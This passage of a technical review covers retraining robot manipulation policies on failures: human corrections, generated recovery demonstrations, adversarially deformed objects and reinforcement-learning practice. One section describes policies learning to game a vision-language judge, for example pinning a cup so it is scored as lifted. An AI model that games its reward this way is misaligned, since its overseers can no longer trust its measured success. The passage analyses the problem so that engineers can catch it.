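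### Learning from imperfect attempts

Leaving out everything the robot did before a takeover is safe, but it may discard a minute of good work from a failed attempt. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence keeps these actions and labels them in its recipe of demonstrations, human corrections and practice. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before success. An action is labeled "positive" if it leads to enough more progress than this network expected, and "negative" otherwise. The VLA trains on all the data with the label as an extra input, and at test time it always receives "positive".

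Human corrections get the positive label automatically, which assumes they are always good. But Amin and colleagues themselves describe interventions as disruptive and uneven in quality. They use them mainly to fix large mistakes, leaving finer improvements to the robot's own practice. They used no corrections for folding T-shirts and shorts, because the policy had become nearly as fast as the expert and was hard to correct. Its throughput still rose by 50% over two rounds.

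The full method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations for the task. The espresso data included 429 attempts with corrections and 414 without, and the laundry data included 287 with and 450 without. Amin and colleagues did not repeat these experiments without the corrections, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from them.

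One of their experiments resembles training on a found failure. They laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly, and trained on attempts from that position. After two rounds, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. They attribute this to reinforcement learning without intervention data, but their appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same experiment, so human corrections may have contributed. The test used the same starting condition as the training, so it measures success only on the failure they trained on.

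*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GR-BC, a method that keeps useful parts of bad attempts without training a second network to judge them. GR-BC builds a graph from all the recordings, using states taken every half second as nodes. Links join consecutive states, and states from different attempts that look alike from every camera and have the gripper in the same position. A shortest-path search backwards from the successful endings estimates how far each state is from success.

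GR-BC then gives each one-second segment a training weight based on $\Delta$, the rise in estimated progress from its start to its end, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\tanh(20\Delta) & \text{if } \Delta > 0.002 \text{ and progress never dips more than } 0.03 \text{ below its starting value,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A segment that raises progress by 0.03 gets a weight of about 1.27. A segment in which the robot presses a graphics card against the wrong part of the board gets a weight of zero, even if the attempt later succeeds. The same rule removes hesitations and bad corrections by the human operator.

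Li and colleagues tested GR-BC on four precise tasks: fitting a part into a socket, inserting a graphics card, tightening two small screws and inserting a memory stick. Its average success rate was about 91%. *Zhejiang University Launches the GR-BC Algorithm* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives 64% for a baseline that weights all segments equally. Li and colleagues report detailed results for the graphics card task, for which operators collected about 120 attempts per round.

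| VLA | After demonstrations only | Equal weights, three rounds | GR-BC, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0% | 63% | 92% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 14% | 35% |
| π0.5 | 3% | 55% | 93% |

The gap is large for all three models, but the baseline is weak. Li and colleagues call it "DAgger-style", yet nobody supplies correct actions for the states in which the robot was in control, so the baseline copies the robot's errors along with the human corrections. The comparison shows that training on mistakes is harmful, but an engineer would most want to know whether GR-BC beats HG-DAgger's simpler rule of keeping only the human segments, which this comparison doesn't show.

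GR-BC also can't replace corrections for a new kind of failure. In a test on the screw task where the graph contained only successful demonstrations, just 12.7% of the states in new failed attempts had any path to success. Segments without such a path get no weight, so a person has to demonstrate a recovery before GR-BC can use them.

### How found failures differ, and what corrections cost

A failure in deployment happens in a real scene, often with a person nearby who can take over. An adversarial search usually returns only a simulated scenario and a success rate. Someone then has to work out when the attempt went wrong and demonstrate a correction, either by teleoperating in the simulator, usually without a sense of touch, or by rebuilding the scenario around a physical robot. Rebuilding is easy if the scenario only needs a blue lamp, but an unusual object may have to be 3D-printed.

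Kelly and colleagues note that a human expert has information missing from the policy's observations. Under strong blue light, an operator standing beside the robot may find the cup easily while the camera image shows almost no contrast. The demonstration is correct, but the policy may be unable to learn from it because the images don't contain the information the operator used. Having the operator work only from the robot's cameras avoids this problem and gives a rough check on whether the scenario is solvable.

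A search mainly reduces the time an operator spends waiting for failures to correct. Suppose an attempt with the cup takes 30 seconds. Under white light the policy fails once in 20 attempts, so the operator waits an average of ten minutes per failure. Under the blue light it fails nine times in ten, so the average wait is about 33 seconds. An operator who starts from a saved simulator state doesn't have to wait.

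Published figures tend to understate the operator's time. The 74% saving in *AutoIntervene* is in recorded control time, which excludes time spent watching. Hu and colleagues exclude attempts that succeed without help from their data budget, though somebody has to supervise them. For assembling cardboard boxes, Amin and colleagues collected 360 attempts with corrections in each round. If each attempt ran to the ten-minute limit, a round would take 60 hours of supervised robot time.

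Retries add to the time needed. At the success rate in *FailPoint-X*, ten accepted recoveries take about 11 attempts. If each attempt takes 30 seconds including the reset, collecting ten recoveries for each of 200 failures would take an operator about 19 hours. A search can find 200 failures much faster than that, so teams have to choose among them, and some generate recoveries automatically.

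## Generating recovery demonstrations without teleoperation

The systems that generate recoveries automatically, most of them in simulation, share a recipe:

1. Restore a state in which the policy has just failed, or create one by disturbing a successful attempt, and vary it to get more.
2. Produce a correction from each state using something with an advantage over the policy, such as the exact positions of the objects, a human correction to copy, or a model that predicts what each action would do.
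3. Keep only the corrections that succeed.
4. Render what the robot's cameras would have recorded, pair the images with the actions and add the result to the training data.

The systems described here use ordinary failures or errors that their designers inject, not failures found by adversarial search. The same method should work well for those failures too, because a search in simulation can save the simulator's state so that it can be restored later.

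Suppose that under blue light the cup policy grips too near the rim, and the cup slips out as the arm lifts it. The engineers have ten simulated recordings of this. They restore each one to the moment after the slip and make 20 copies, moving the cup and the gripper by a few centimetres and letting the physics run until the cup settles. They discard 30 of the 200 copies because the cup rolls off the table or ends up back in the gripper. The cup is upright in 100 of the remaining copies and on its side in the other 70.

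A motion planner then reads the cup's exact position from the simulator, backs the gripper away, approaches again and lifts the cup. It succeeds with 95 of the upright cups and 28 of the others, so the ten slips yield 123 recovery demonstrations. The engineers cut the slip out of each recording and keep the blue light on when they render the images.

### Planners that have the exact positions

*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) creates failures by spoiling successful attempts. A planner solves a simulated task by moving the arm through a series of poses. The system shifts or rotates one pose by a random amount, or freezes the arm for a while, and keeps the attempt if the task then fails. It computes a corrective movement as the difference between a pose on the failed path and one on the correct path. It then replays the attempt with that movement added, and keeps the correction only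 if the task succeeds. Three tasks with cubes yielded about 131,000 failure-correction pairs.

Lin and colleagues used these pairs to train a separate vision-language model instead of retraining a policy. The model takes control every ten steps, checks for a failure and issues a correction if it detects one. With this assistant, average success rose from 14.7% to 37.3% for OpenVLA, from 90.7% to 98.7% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 78.7% to 82.7% for π0-FAST. Each average covers 75 attempts, so the gain for π0-FAST is three extra successes. The baseline was the same VLA working alone, so the results don't show how much the VLAs would have gained from training on the corrections.

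Random errors may not resemble the ones a policy makes. In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first run the policy 100 times and measure how far out of place the gripper or object was at each failure. They fit a probability distribution to these errors for each stage of the task, sample new errors from it and have a planner correct them. On five simulated tasks, π0 averaged 56.6% success with this method and 44.4% with errors drawn uniformly from the same range. Only the distribution of errors differed, so this is good evidence for generating errors that resemble the policy's own. To apply the method to a failure found by adversarial search, an engineer could run the policy repeatedly in that scenario.

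Both versions also had a monitor that tracked the objects in 3D and signaled when the policy should make a correction. In a separate comparison, training on the corrections raised π0's average from 31.6% to 40.8%, and adding the monitor raised it to 54.8%. The policy had apparently learned the movements but often failed to use them at the right time.

### Multiplying a few human corrections

A planner needs a model of the task, which may be hard to write for delicate insertions. Hoque, Mandlekar and colleagues (2024), in *IntervenGen*, start instead from ten human corrections and turn them into 1,000. The failures come from giving the policy a wrong estimate of where an object is. For each new correction, the system places the object somewhere else, draws a new error in the estimate and runs the policy until it makes a mistake. It then adapts a human correction to the new scene. If $T_t$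 is the gripper's pose at step $t$ of the human correction, $O$ the object's pose at the time and $O'$ its pose now, the new gripper pose is

$$T'_t = O'\,O^{-1}\,T_t.$$

Here $O^{-1}T_t$ is the gripper's pose relative to the object, and multiplying it by $O'$ recreates that relative pose in the new scene. The robot moves in a straight line to the start of the adapted correction, then replays it. If the robot completes the task, the system keeps the recording and removes the part with the mistake.

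| Data added to the original training set | Nut insertion | Two-piece assembly | Coffee pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 6% | 2% |
| 10 human corrections | 40% | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000 demonstrations generated from 10 full human ones | 64% | 16% | 18% |
| 1,000 generated corrections, reusing the 10 original mistakes | 86% | 52% | 42% |
| 1,000 generated corrections with new mistakes | 98% | 70% | 80% |

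These figures are for the best of about 40 checkpoints in each training run, so they are all probably a little high. But running the policy to produce new mistakes added between 12 and 38 percentage points, which is too much for checkpoint selection to explain.

A generated correction improves a policy less than a human one does. On the assembly task, 100 generated corrections led to 24% success, compared with 46% for 100 human corrections. But the 100 human corrections took about 30 minutes to collect, while the ten that Hoque and colleagues expanded into generated ones took under four. With 5,000 generated corrections, success reached 88%. A block-grasping policy trained this way in simulation succeeded in nine of ten attempts on a real arm, while the original policy failed in all ten.

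### Starting from a failure on a real robot

A failure on a physical robot leaves no simulator state to restore. *Fail2Progress* rebuilds the scene from the robot's depth data using simple shapes, and then looks for variations that preserve the relations between objects at the time of the failure, such as one object being inside another. It treats each variation as a point $x_i$ and moves all $M$ points together, a method called Stein variational inference:

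$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[k(x_j,x_i)\,\nabla_{x_j}\log p(x_j) + \nabla_{x_j}k(x_j,x_i)\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $p(x)$ is high for scenes that match the failure, and $k$ measures how similar two scenes are. The first term moves the points towards matching scenes, and the second pushes similar scenes apart so that they don't all become the same. A further round of inference picks the robot's actions, favouring those whose outcomes are most uncertain under the current model.

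*Fail2Progress* uses the resulting 20 scenes to retrain a model that predicts the effects of skills such as pushing, rather than a policy. A planner uses this model to choose what to do. The method needs no success filter because a failed push is as useful as a successful one for learning the effects of pushing. On a tabletop tidying task, success rose from 11% to 86%, compared with 24% for planning again after each failure without retraining, 53% for sampling scenes until they fit the failure, and 45% for optimising scenes one at a time. The method is therefore a good way to generate scenes, but a policy would still need a correction for each scene.

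Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, correct real failures without a simulator. Their method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction, uses a dynamics model $f$, which predicts what the scene will look like after a movement, and a value model $V$, which estimates progress towards success. Both learn first from about a million samples of human video and then from the robot's own attempts. For each state $o_t$ in a failed attempt, the method finds a similar-looking state at a similar point in a successful attempt. It blends the policy's outputs for the two states in various proportions to get candidate movements $a^{(n)}$, and selects

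$$a^* = \arg\max_{a^{(n)}} V\big(f(o_t, a^{(n)})\big).$$

The correction goes into the training data if the matched state is close enough and the predicted progress is high enough. People reset the scenes and label each attempt as a success or failure, but they don't demonstrate corrections.

Each policy began with 25 teleoperated demonstrations of its task. After two rounds of 20 attempts, average success over seven real tasks rose from 40% to 81%. On the five tasks with a mobile robot, it rose from 41.3% to 85.3%. A policy retrained on the same attempts without the corrections reached 62.7%, so the corrections account for about half of that gain. RISE, another method, which trains on attempts generated by a video model, reached 76.0%.

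This method's filter relies on predictions, since the robot never tries a correction before training on it. Chen and colleagues had the robot carry out the top-ranked correction from each of 30 failed states, and it recovered in 19. The ranking matters, because policies trained on randomly chosen candidates reached only 52.0%, worse than using no corrections.

### RoboCoEvo: recoveries written by a coding agent

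Each of these methods relies on a correction procedure that people designed in advance. *RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent based on the language model GPT-6 Astra to write the procedures and revise them as the policy changes. The paper's hardest test is BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of long household tasks for a simulated two-armed mobile robot.

The policy attempts each task 50 times, and the agent reviews 20 of the failures and groups them into failure modes, meaning failures that stall at the same step in the same way. In one mode, the robot stands in front of closed drawers with both hands full. For each mode, the agent writes a detector that scans the recorded positions and facts (such as "the drawer is open") for corrective states, where the failure first appears, and preventive states, which come earlier, while the robot can still avoid the failure. If a cup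 slips from the gripper, the corrective state would come just after the slip, and a preventive state might come while the gripper is still approaching the cup.

The agent then creates more states by editing these. It decides which details can change without changing the failure mode, including the position of the robot's base, its joints, the objects' positions and some of the facts. In the closed-drawer example, an edit could move the robot but would have to leave its hands full and the drawers shut. In an edited preventive state, the failure can't have happened yet, because the robot must still be able to avoid it.

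The agent writes one recovery program to handle all the states of a failure mode, using planned motions and basic skills, and tests it on held-out states. Qi and colleagues accept the program if it completes the failed step in at least 70% of these states. The program then runs on the detected and edited states without further help from the agent, and only the successful recoveries join the original demonstrations for retraining.

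The table gives success rates on BEHAVIOR-1K before retraining and after each of two rounds.

| Task | Original policy | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning on a radio | 45% | 48% | 70% |
| Picking up trash | 43% | 58% | 65% |
| Putting away Halloween decorations | 8% | 13% | 18% |
| Cleaning up plates and food | 23% | 33% | 35% |
| Canning meat | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Setting mousetraps | 20% | 25% | 18% |
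| Average | 23% | 29% | 34% |

Each task's figure covers 40 attempts, so the drop on mousetraps from ten successes to seven could be chance. The policy never finished canning meat, but it opened the jar in 79% of attempts, up from 24%. Fetching the sausage then became the main obstacle. Average success also rose from 79% to 93% on RoboTwin, a benchmark of two-armed tabletop tasks, and from 79% to 91% on ten kitchen tasks in RoboCasa. All of these are gains in nominal performance.

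On BEHAVIOR-1K, the policy mostly learned to recover from its errors rather than avoid them. After the first round, the targeted failures still occurred in 69% of attempts, down from 73%, but the policy recovered from 44% of them, up from 28%. On RoboTwin, it improved at both avoiding errors and recovering from them.

The agent's programs also went out of date quickly. The first-round programs detected and recovered from 85% of the original policy's failure states, but only 27% of the retrained policy's. After the agent revised the programs, that rose to 78%.

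Qi and colleagues tested the parts of the method on the trash task, adding about the same amount of data each time. The Q-score is the share of goal conditions met at the end of an attempt.

| Added data | Q-score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.633 | 42.5% |
| Successful attempts and ordinary demonstrations | 0.642 | 35% |
| A separate recovery program for each failure | 0.267 | 20% |
| Separate programs, plus edited states | 0.483 | 37.5% |
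| One program per failure mode | 0.758 | 50% |
| One program per failure mode, plus edited states | 0.84 | 58% |

Training on the recoveries in the third row more than halved the Q-score, even though every one had succeeded. Qi and colleagues attribute this to inconsistency, because the robot can reach the same point with many combinations of base, trunk and arm positions, and separately written programs used different ones. Each variant had only one training run, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. Editing states also cut the simulation time for the shared programs from 147 to 36 GPU hours, because 50 recorded attempts supplied enough failures, where 499 had been necessary before.

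### What the success filter removes and what it misses

Let $q(s)$ be how often failure state $s$ occurs among the states to be corrected, and $c(s)$ the probability that the correction succeeds from it. After filtering, the state's share of the training data is proportional to

$$q(s)\,c(s).$$

In the cup example, cups lying on their side made up 70 of the 170 failure states (41%) but only 28 of the 123 demonstrations (23%). If $c(s)=0$, the failure state never appears in the demonstrations, however common it is. Retrying from the same state helps only when $c(s)$ is above zero. Adversarial search makes this problem worse because it selects difficult cases.

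The same bias appears in Dynamics-Guided Action Correction. Chen and colleagues examined 37 failed attempts. All 14 with small errors contributed corrections to the training data, compared with 10 of the 15 with larger errors. Three of the eight irreversible failures also contributed corrections, although no correction could have worked. RoboCoEvo produces recovery data for a failure mode only if the agent can write a program that meets the 70% threshold.

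More data for the hard cases may not be enough. Xiao and colleagues trained π0 on 50 corrections for each type of failure. With the monitor, π0 recovered from 57.2% of simple misalignments but only 21.2% of harder failures such as tipped or dropped objects. Engineers should at least count what the filter discards and consider having a person demonstrate those cases. When recording whole tasks, *TANDEM* (2026) similarly uses a planner for routine picking and placing and has a person teleoperate the stages the planner can't handle.

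A planner, like a human operator who sees more than the cameras do, can produce correct demonstrations that the policy can't learn from. It will pick up the cup even in total darkness, and the filter will count this as a success. Hoque and colleagues therefore require the robot's observations to include something that explains the correction. In most of their tasks, they gave the robot better information about the object's position once it touched the object.

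The filter also misses errors that the robot later corrects. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 recordings with a clean first grasp and 500 in which the cup slips and the robot recovers. If the engineers leave the slips in, a third of the recorded first grasps are slips, and a policy that reproduces the data faithfully will slip about a third of the time. It will also recover, so the slips may not show up in its success rate. Cutting the slips out of the recordings keeps the policy from learning to imitate them, but doesn't improve its first grasp.

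Finally, a robot can complete one step without completing the task. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) checks each correction by executing it again before using it for training. In simulation, this raised the recovery rate from 12.8% for the best alternative to 26.3%, but raised the rate of complete success only from 15.8% to 16.8%.

### Planned motion and simulated contact

A planner's solution can be correct and still be hard for a policy to learn. *DATAFARM* (2026) reports that training π0.5-DROID, a pretrained VLA, on a planner's demonstrations raised its average success on three tabletop tasks from 1.7% to only 8.3%, even though the planner could solve them. The planner's motions can differ from those in the pretraining data in joint positions, style and speed. *DATAFARM* addresses this by making the planner prefer motions that resemble the pretraining data. Adapted human corrections have less of this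 problem because most of the movement came from a person.

Errors in simulated contact matter most for failures like the slipping cup. Whether a cup slips depends on friction, the softness of the fingertips and the point of contact, and a small error in any of these can change the outcome. *Fail2Progress* assigns preset friction values and fits shapes such as boxes and drawers to the objects it sees. A cup modelled as a box would stay where it fell instead of rolling away, so the generated recoveries would start from the wrong places. Hoque and colleagues limit their method to rigid objects and slow movements, where simulation is more reliable. Xiao and colleagues went back to teleoperation to record the corrections for their physical robot.

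## Learning by trial and error in the failing scenarios

Engineers can also repair a policy without supplying examples of correct behaviour. They put it back into a fixed set of scenarios where the search found that it failed, let it try many times, and use reinforcement learning to make successful actions more likely. For example, a policy can learn to grasp a cup under blue light without a demonstration, provided that it sometimes succeeds and there is a way to detect success. In other methods, an adversary keeps adapting while the policy trains.

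### What the policy learns from an attempt

PPO, the algorithm that Goel and colleagues use, compares each attempt with a baseline. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, use a simple version. The policy makes $K$ attempts from the same starting point, and the advantage of attempt $k$ is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

$$A_k = r_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} r_j.$$

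Suppose the cup policy makes eight attempts under blue light and one succeeds. The success has an advantage of 1, and each failure has an advantage of $0 - 1/7 \approx -0.14$. Training then minimises

$$L = -\min\big(\eta_k A_k,\ \text{clip}(\eta_k, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_k\big),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the probability of the attempt's actions under the updated policy, divided by their probability under the policy that made the attempt. This makes the actions in the successful attempt more probable and those in the other seven slightly less so. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the formula gives no reason to raise the ratio above 1.2 or lower it below 0.8, so one lucky attempt can't change the policy too much.

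If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem in GRPO, a related algorithm, where weak VLAs fail so often that training makes little progress. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success and one failure in eight attempts is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$. This is 57% for $p = 0.1$, 8% for $p = 0.01$ and zero for $p = 0$. The average squared advantage is proportional to $p(1-p)$, the boundary score that Rutherford and colleagues use to select scenarios, so that score also measures how much the policy can learn from practising in them.

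### A reward, resets and some successes

The reward can be simple. Amin and colleagues subtract 1 for every step and a large penalty if the attempt fails, so faster successes score higher. The only label they need is whether each attempt succeeded. An adversarial search already includes a way to detect failure, which can also supply the reward.

Training takes thousands of attempts, and each must start from the restored scenario, which is much easier to arrange in a simulator than on a physical robot.

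Learning by trial and error requires some successes, but an adversarial search that minimises success may return scenarios with none. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods outside robotics, on a path-finding problem that the starting model never solved. The success rate stayed at zero with all four, including two that estimated the value of intermediate steps and trained for about five times as long. When the model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four methods learned the task.

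Engineers can get the first successes in several ways. The most direct is to train the policy on demonstrations before practice begins. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) instead uses occasional guidance from a VLA and later switches it off. It did this on tasks where PPO alone often learned nothing useful. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* changes the instruction to match what the robot did. If the robot puts the tape in the bowl when told to put the green container there, the attempt counts as a success at "put the tape in the bowl". Changing the instruction wouldn't help much when a gripper closes on air, because the robot hasn't done anything useful under any instruction. For the cup policy, engineers could also start with a faint blue light and strengthen it as the policy improves.

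### Retraining on deformed plugs

Geometric Red-Teaming (Goel et al., Conference on Robot Learning, 2025) is the clearest example of this approach applied to adversarially found failures. Its search changes the shape of an object, represented as a mesh of triangles. The search moves some points on the mesh, called handles, while others, called anchors, stay fixed. Each triangle has a matrix describing how it stretches and turns. A solver finds the point positions that best fit these matrices, and gradient descent adjusts the matrices until the handles reach their targets. The surface in between bends smoothly. On a USB plug, for example, anchors on the connector preserve the part that has to fit the socket.

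A vision-language model can choose the handles from four labelled views of the object. It was less reliable on parts such as USB connectors, so Goel and colleagues let people choose the handles instead.

In each round of the evolutionary search, the policy tries ten candidate shapes, each made by slightly moving a random half of the handles. After ten rounds, which take between half an hour and four hours on one GPU, the search returns the worst shape found. On 22 household objects, the worst shapes reduced a grasping network's success rate by an average of 76.3% relative to the original objects. Random deformations of the same handles reduced it by 65.1%, so most of the drop didn't depend on the optimizer.

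Goel and colleagues retrained two kinds of plug-insertion policy on the resulting objects, which they call "CrashShapes". The state-based policy receives joint positions, the gripper's pose and an estimate of the target's position. The point-cloud policy also receives 500 points from depth cameras. They trained one copy of the state-based policy on CS-1, another on CS-2, and a single point-cloud policy on five other shapes together. All three also practised with the normal plug. The policies had originally learned the task with PPO, so a detailed reward already existed. It scores how close the plug is to its final position, checks for overlap between plug and socket, and adds a bonus once the plug engages.

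| Policy and test | Deformed plug, before | Deformed plug, after | Normal plug, before | Normal plug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-based, CS-1, simulation | 25.0% | 87.8% | 96% | 87.5% |
| State-based, CS-2, simulation | 45.0% | 93.8% | 96% | 96.0% |
| Point-cloud, five shapes, simulation | 31.3% | 81.3% | 86% | 87.3% |
| State-based, CS-1, real arm | 22.5% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| State-based, CS-2, real arm | 55% | 82.5% | 90% | 95% |

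The gains are large, and the policies needed no further training on the real arm. But the original policy succeeded in one in four attempts even on CS-1, so PPO had plenty of successes to learn from. The results don't show whether the method would work on a shape where the policy never succeeds, although the reward for getting closer might help.

In simulation, the CS-1 policy does worse on the normal plug. Goel and colleagues report "no degradation", but with 128 attempts per test, the drop is unlikely to be chance. The drop on the real arm, from 36 successes in 40 attempts to 34, could easily be chance. Because of the losses on normal plugs, retraining on CS-1 raises overall success in simulation only if more than about 12% of the plugs the robot handles are like CS-1.

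One possible reason for the loss is that none of the state-based policy's inputs describe the plug's shape. The policy can't distinguish the two plugs until contact affects the arm's movement, so it may need one approach that works for both. That approach might also work for other deformed plugs, or only for CS-1.

The experiments can't settle this because they never test a policy on a deformed plug it wasn't trained on. Goel and colleagues had already printed both CS-1 and CS-2, so they could have tested each policy on the other's plug with 80 more attempts. Their appendix reports no tests on unseen shapes and no new search against a retrained policy, although a search takes at most four hours.

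### Practising with random noise

Zhang and colleagues use random disturbances rather than failures found by search. While training OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, on LIBERO tasks, they distort its camera images and add random errors to its movements. They also add two penalties to the PPO loss, one for sharp reactions by the policy to small changes in its observations and one for large changes in its average action from one update to the next. In one variant, the noise increases when the recent success rate is above 80% and decreases when it is below 60%, so the policy usually has some successes to learn from.

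| Policy | Distorted images | Noisy actions | Rotated images and noisy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.6% | 53.5% | 69.5% |
| RIPT-VLA (reinforcement learning without the penalties) | 80.8% | 50.5% | 78.2% |
| RobustVLA | 82.5% | 54.8% | 78.7% |
| RobustVLA with adjusted noise | 82.2% | 54.7% | 82.1% |

With one kind of disturbance at a time, RobustVLA gains less than two percentage points over OpenVLA-OFT. The gain is larger under the combined disturbances in the last column, but RIPT-VLA achieves most of it too. On the longest tasks, RobustVLA succeeded in 53.2% of attempts with rotated images alone and in 75.2% when its actions were noisy as well. Adding noise shouldn't raise the success rate by 22 points, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, and the combined results need caution.

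Training and testing used the same kinds of disturbance. The action noise in training ranged from 0 to 0.3, which covers all three levels in the tests. The results therefore show resistance to noise that the policy had trained on, and give little evidence of how it would handle blue light or a deformed plug. Zhang and colleagues don't report success rates on undisturbed tasks after training, so the effect on those tasks is unknown.

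### Practice compared with demonstrations

*Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) provides a better test of whether practice carries over. Its approach is called Failure-Boundary Learning, and its method is called DLS, for "discover, localize, shape". The policy runs into the failures by itself while practising in a digital twin, a simulation built to match the real workspace.

They first train a VLA on 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones, then let it practise in 128 simulated copies of the workspace. The reward depends on how far each attempt gets. For placing a block on a coaster, the phases are reaching (worth 0.10), grasping (0.25), moving across (0.20) and placing (0.45). If the robot gets 40% of the way through placing and then fails, the attempt earns $0.10 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.73$. Each action then gets a label

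$$y = 2r - 1,$$

where $r$ is 0.73 for actions in the three completed phases and 0 for actions in the failed one. The labels are 0.46 and −1, so training encourages the first three phases and discourages what the robot did while placing. If the attempt fails at the grasp, it earns less than 0.35, and even the actions that brought the gripper to the block get a negative label.

In simulation, the objects' positions varied and the camera moved by up to 1 degree and 2 cm. The harder test on the real robot also changed the tablecloth, the background and the lighting, which dimmed from 980 to 560 lux and came from one side. The table gives average success for π0.5 over three tasks, and each average covers 90 attempts.

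| Training | Ordinary conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real demonstrations | 67.8% | 52.2% |
| 100 real demonstrations | 78.9% | 54.4% |
| 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations | 56.7% | 41.1% |
| The same, then PPO | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| The same, then DLS | 84.4% | 72.2% |

Practice clearly helped, even under lighting and backgrounds that were not among the variations described for training. This is stronger evidence of robustness than a test on the training scenarios would be, though nobody searched for the conditions in which the retrained policy does worst. The gap between DLS and PPO is small enough to be chance, and PPO used only a success-or-failure reward, so most of the benefit seems to come from practice rather than from the phases.

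Doubling the number of real demonstrations took about two hours of an operator's time and raised success in changed conditions by only 2.2 points. DLS used 96 GPU-hours and did 20 points better than the policy trained on the first 50 demonstrations. Chen and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations help less than DLS. But the demonstrations were recorded in ordinary lighting, so the experiment compares trial-and-error practice with more ordinary data. Fifty corrective demonstrations recorded under dim, one-sided light might have done much better. DLS also requires about two hours of human work to set up each new task, plus the time to obtain 3D models of its objects.

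Another of their experiments helps show which failures practice can repair. They restored the simulator to various points in 192 failed attempts and let the policy continue from each point 16 to 32 times to estimate its chance of recovering. After training, that chance fell below 50% 31 steps later than before. It rose by 21.3 percentage points near the original 50% point but by only 3.8 points deep in the failure, so practice mostly helped where the policy could almost recover already. Without demonstrations, practice on the plug task led to almost no successes.

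Human demonstrations work better than practice in scenarios where the policy never succeeds, but practice works better when the policy succeeds occasionally and the movement is hard to demonstrate, such as inserting a plug by remote control without feeling the contact. Practice also avoids the problem of demonstrators seeing more than the robot's cameras do, because the policy can only learn behaviour that its own observations support. Like demonstrations, though, practice can't supply information the cameras miss. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the remaining failures occurred where a single camera couldn't show how far away an object was.

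The two approaches combine naturally. A few corrective demonstrations could raise the success rate in a failing scenario from zero to perhaps 20%, and trial and error could then raise it further. None of these studies tests that combination on failures found by adversarial search.

### Practising on a physical robot

Failing scenarios are awkward to practise on a real robot because the robot fails in them so often. Under the blue light, about 45 of the first 50 attempts with the cup would fail, and some might break the cup. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent the failures that need a person to step in, such as hitting a fragile object or pushing something out of reach.

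The FARL method trains three models before practice begins: a task policy, a recovery policy that moves away from danger, and a world model that predicts the next few steps. During practice, the world model predicts the risk of each action the task policy proposes. If the risk is too high, the recovery policy acts instead. PPO then updates the task policy using the resulting attempts.

In four simulated tasks, such as pushing an object past a fragile vase, FARL had 43.6% fewer episodes with such failures than the same kind of training without protection. Each run still had about 880 to 3,390 such episodes in a million steps. On a real arm, with 50 practice attempts per task, FARL reduced failures by 73.1%. Preparing each real task took 30 to 60 minutes of teleoperation, including demonstrations of recoveries and failures.

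FARL's effect on how well the robot learns is less clear. Li and colleagues report that performance on the real arm improved by 11.3%, which matches the average rise in reward from before practice to after. By the same calculation, the unprotected method improved by about 15%, though it started lower and finished behind FARL on two of the three tasks. The robot was tested on the same tasks it had practiced, with no new types of perturbation, so the experiments don't show that FARL makes the trained policy more robust, although it does make practice safer. A recovery policy that takes over early may even keep the task policy out of the situations engineers want it to learn from.

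### How reward errors enter

A mistake in the reward can be worse than a mistake in a human demonstration. The demonstration gives the policy one bad example, but the policy will repeat whatever earns reward. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes this problem with general vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini, that judged a robot's progress from video. The robots learned behaviour that raised the predicted progress without completing the task. The models missed brief events, misread partly hidden objects and gave credit when the task only looked nearly finished.

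This problem is worse in the failing scenarios because the policy rarely succeeds in them. Suppose the cup policy lifts the cup in 10% of attempts under blue light, and the judge wrongly passes another 5% in which the gripper only pins the cup against the tray. A third of the rewarded attempts are then false successes. If the policy lifts the cup in only 1% of attempts and the judge still wrongly passes 5%, five out of six are false. Pinning the cup may also be easier to learn than lifting it, in which case it will become more common with each update. If the engineers use the same judge to test the retrained policy, the increase in pinning will look like a repair.

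Rewards for partial progress give the policy more to learn from, but they also add more values that can be set wrong. When Chen and colleagues changed the reward for each phase of the task by up to 50%, success in simulation fell from 79.4% to 74.8%. Reversing the order of the rewards, so that early phases earned what late ones should have, lowered it to 63.3%. That was worse than rewarding only the end of the task, which gave 67.7%.

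The simulator's physics also affects the reward. When Chen and colleagues changed object sizes by up to 20% and friction by up to a factor of four, the reward labels matched the originals in 82.6% of attempts, and the success rate fell to 71.9%. A physical test, such as Goel and colleagues' test with printed plugs, can catch errors that a simulator's judge would miss.

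## Running the adversary throughout training

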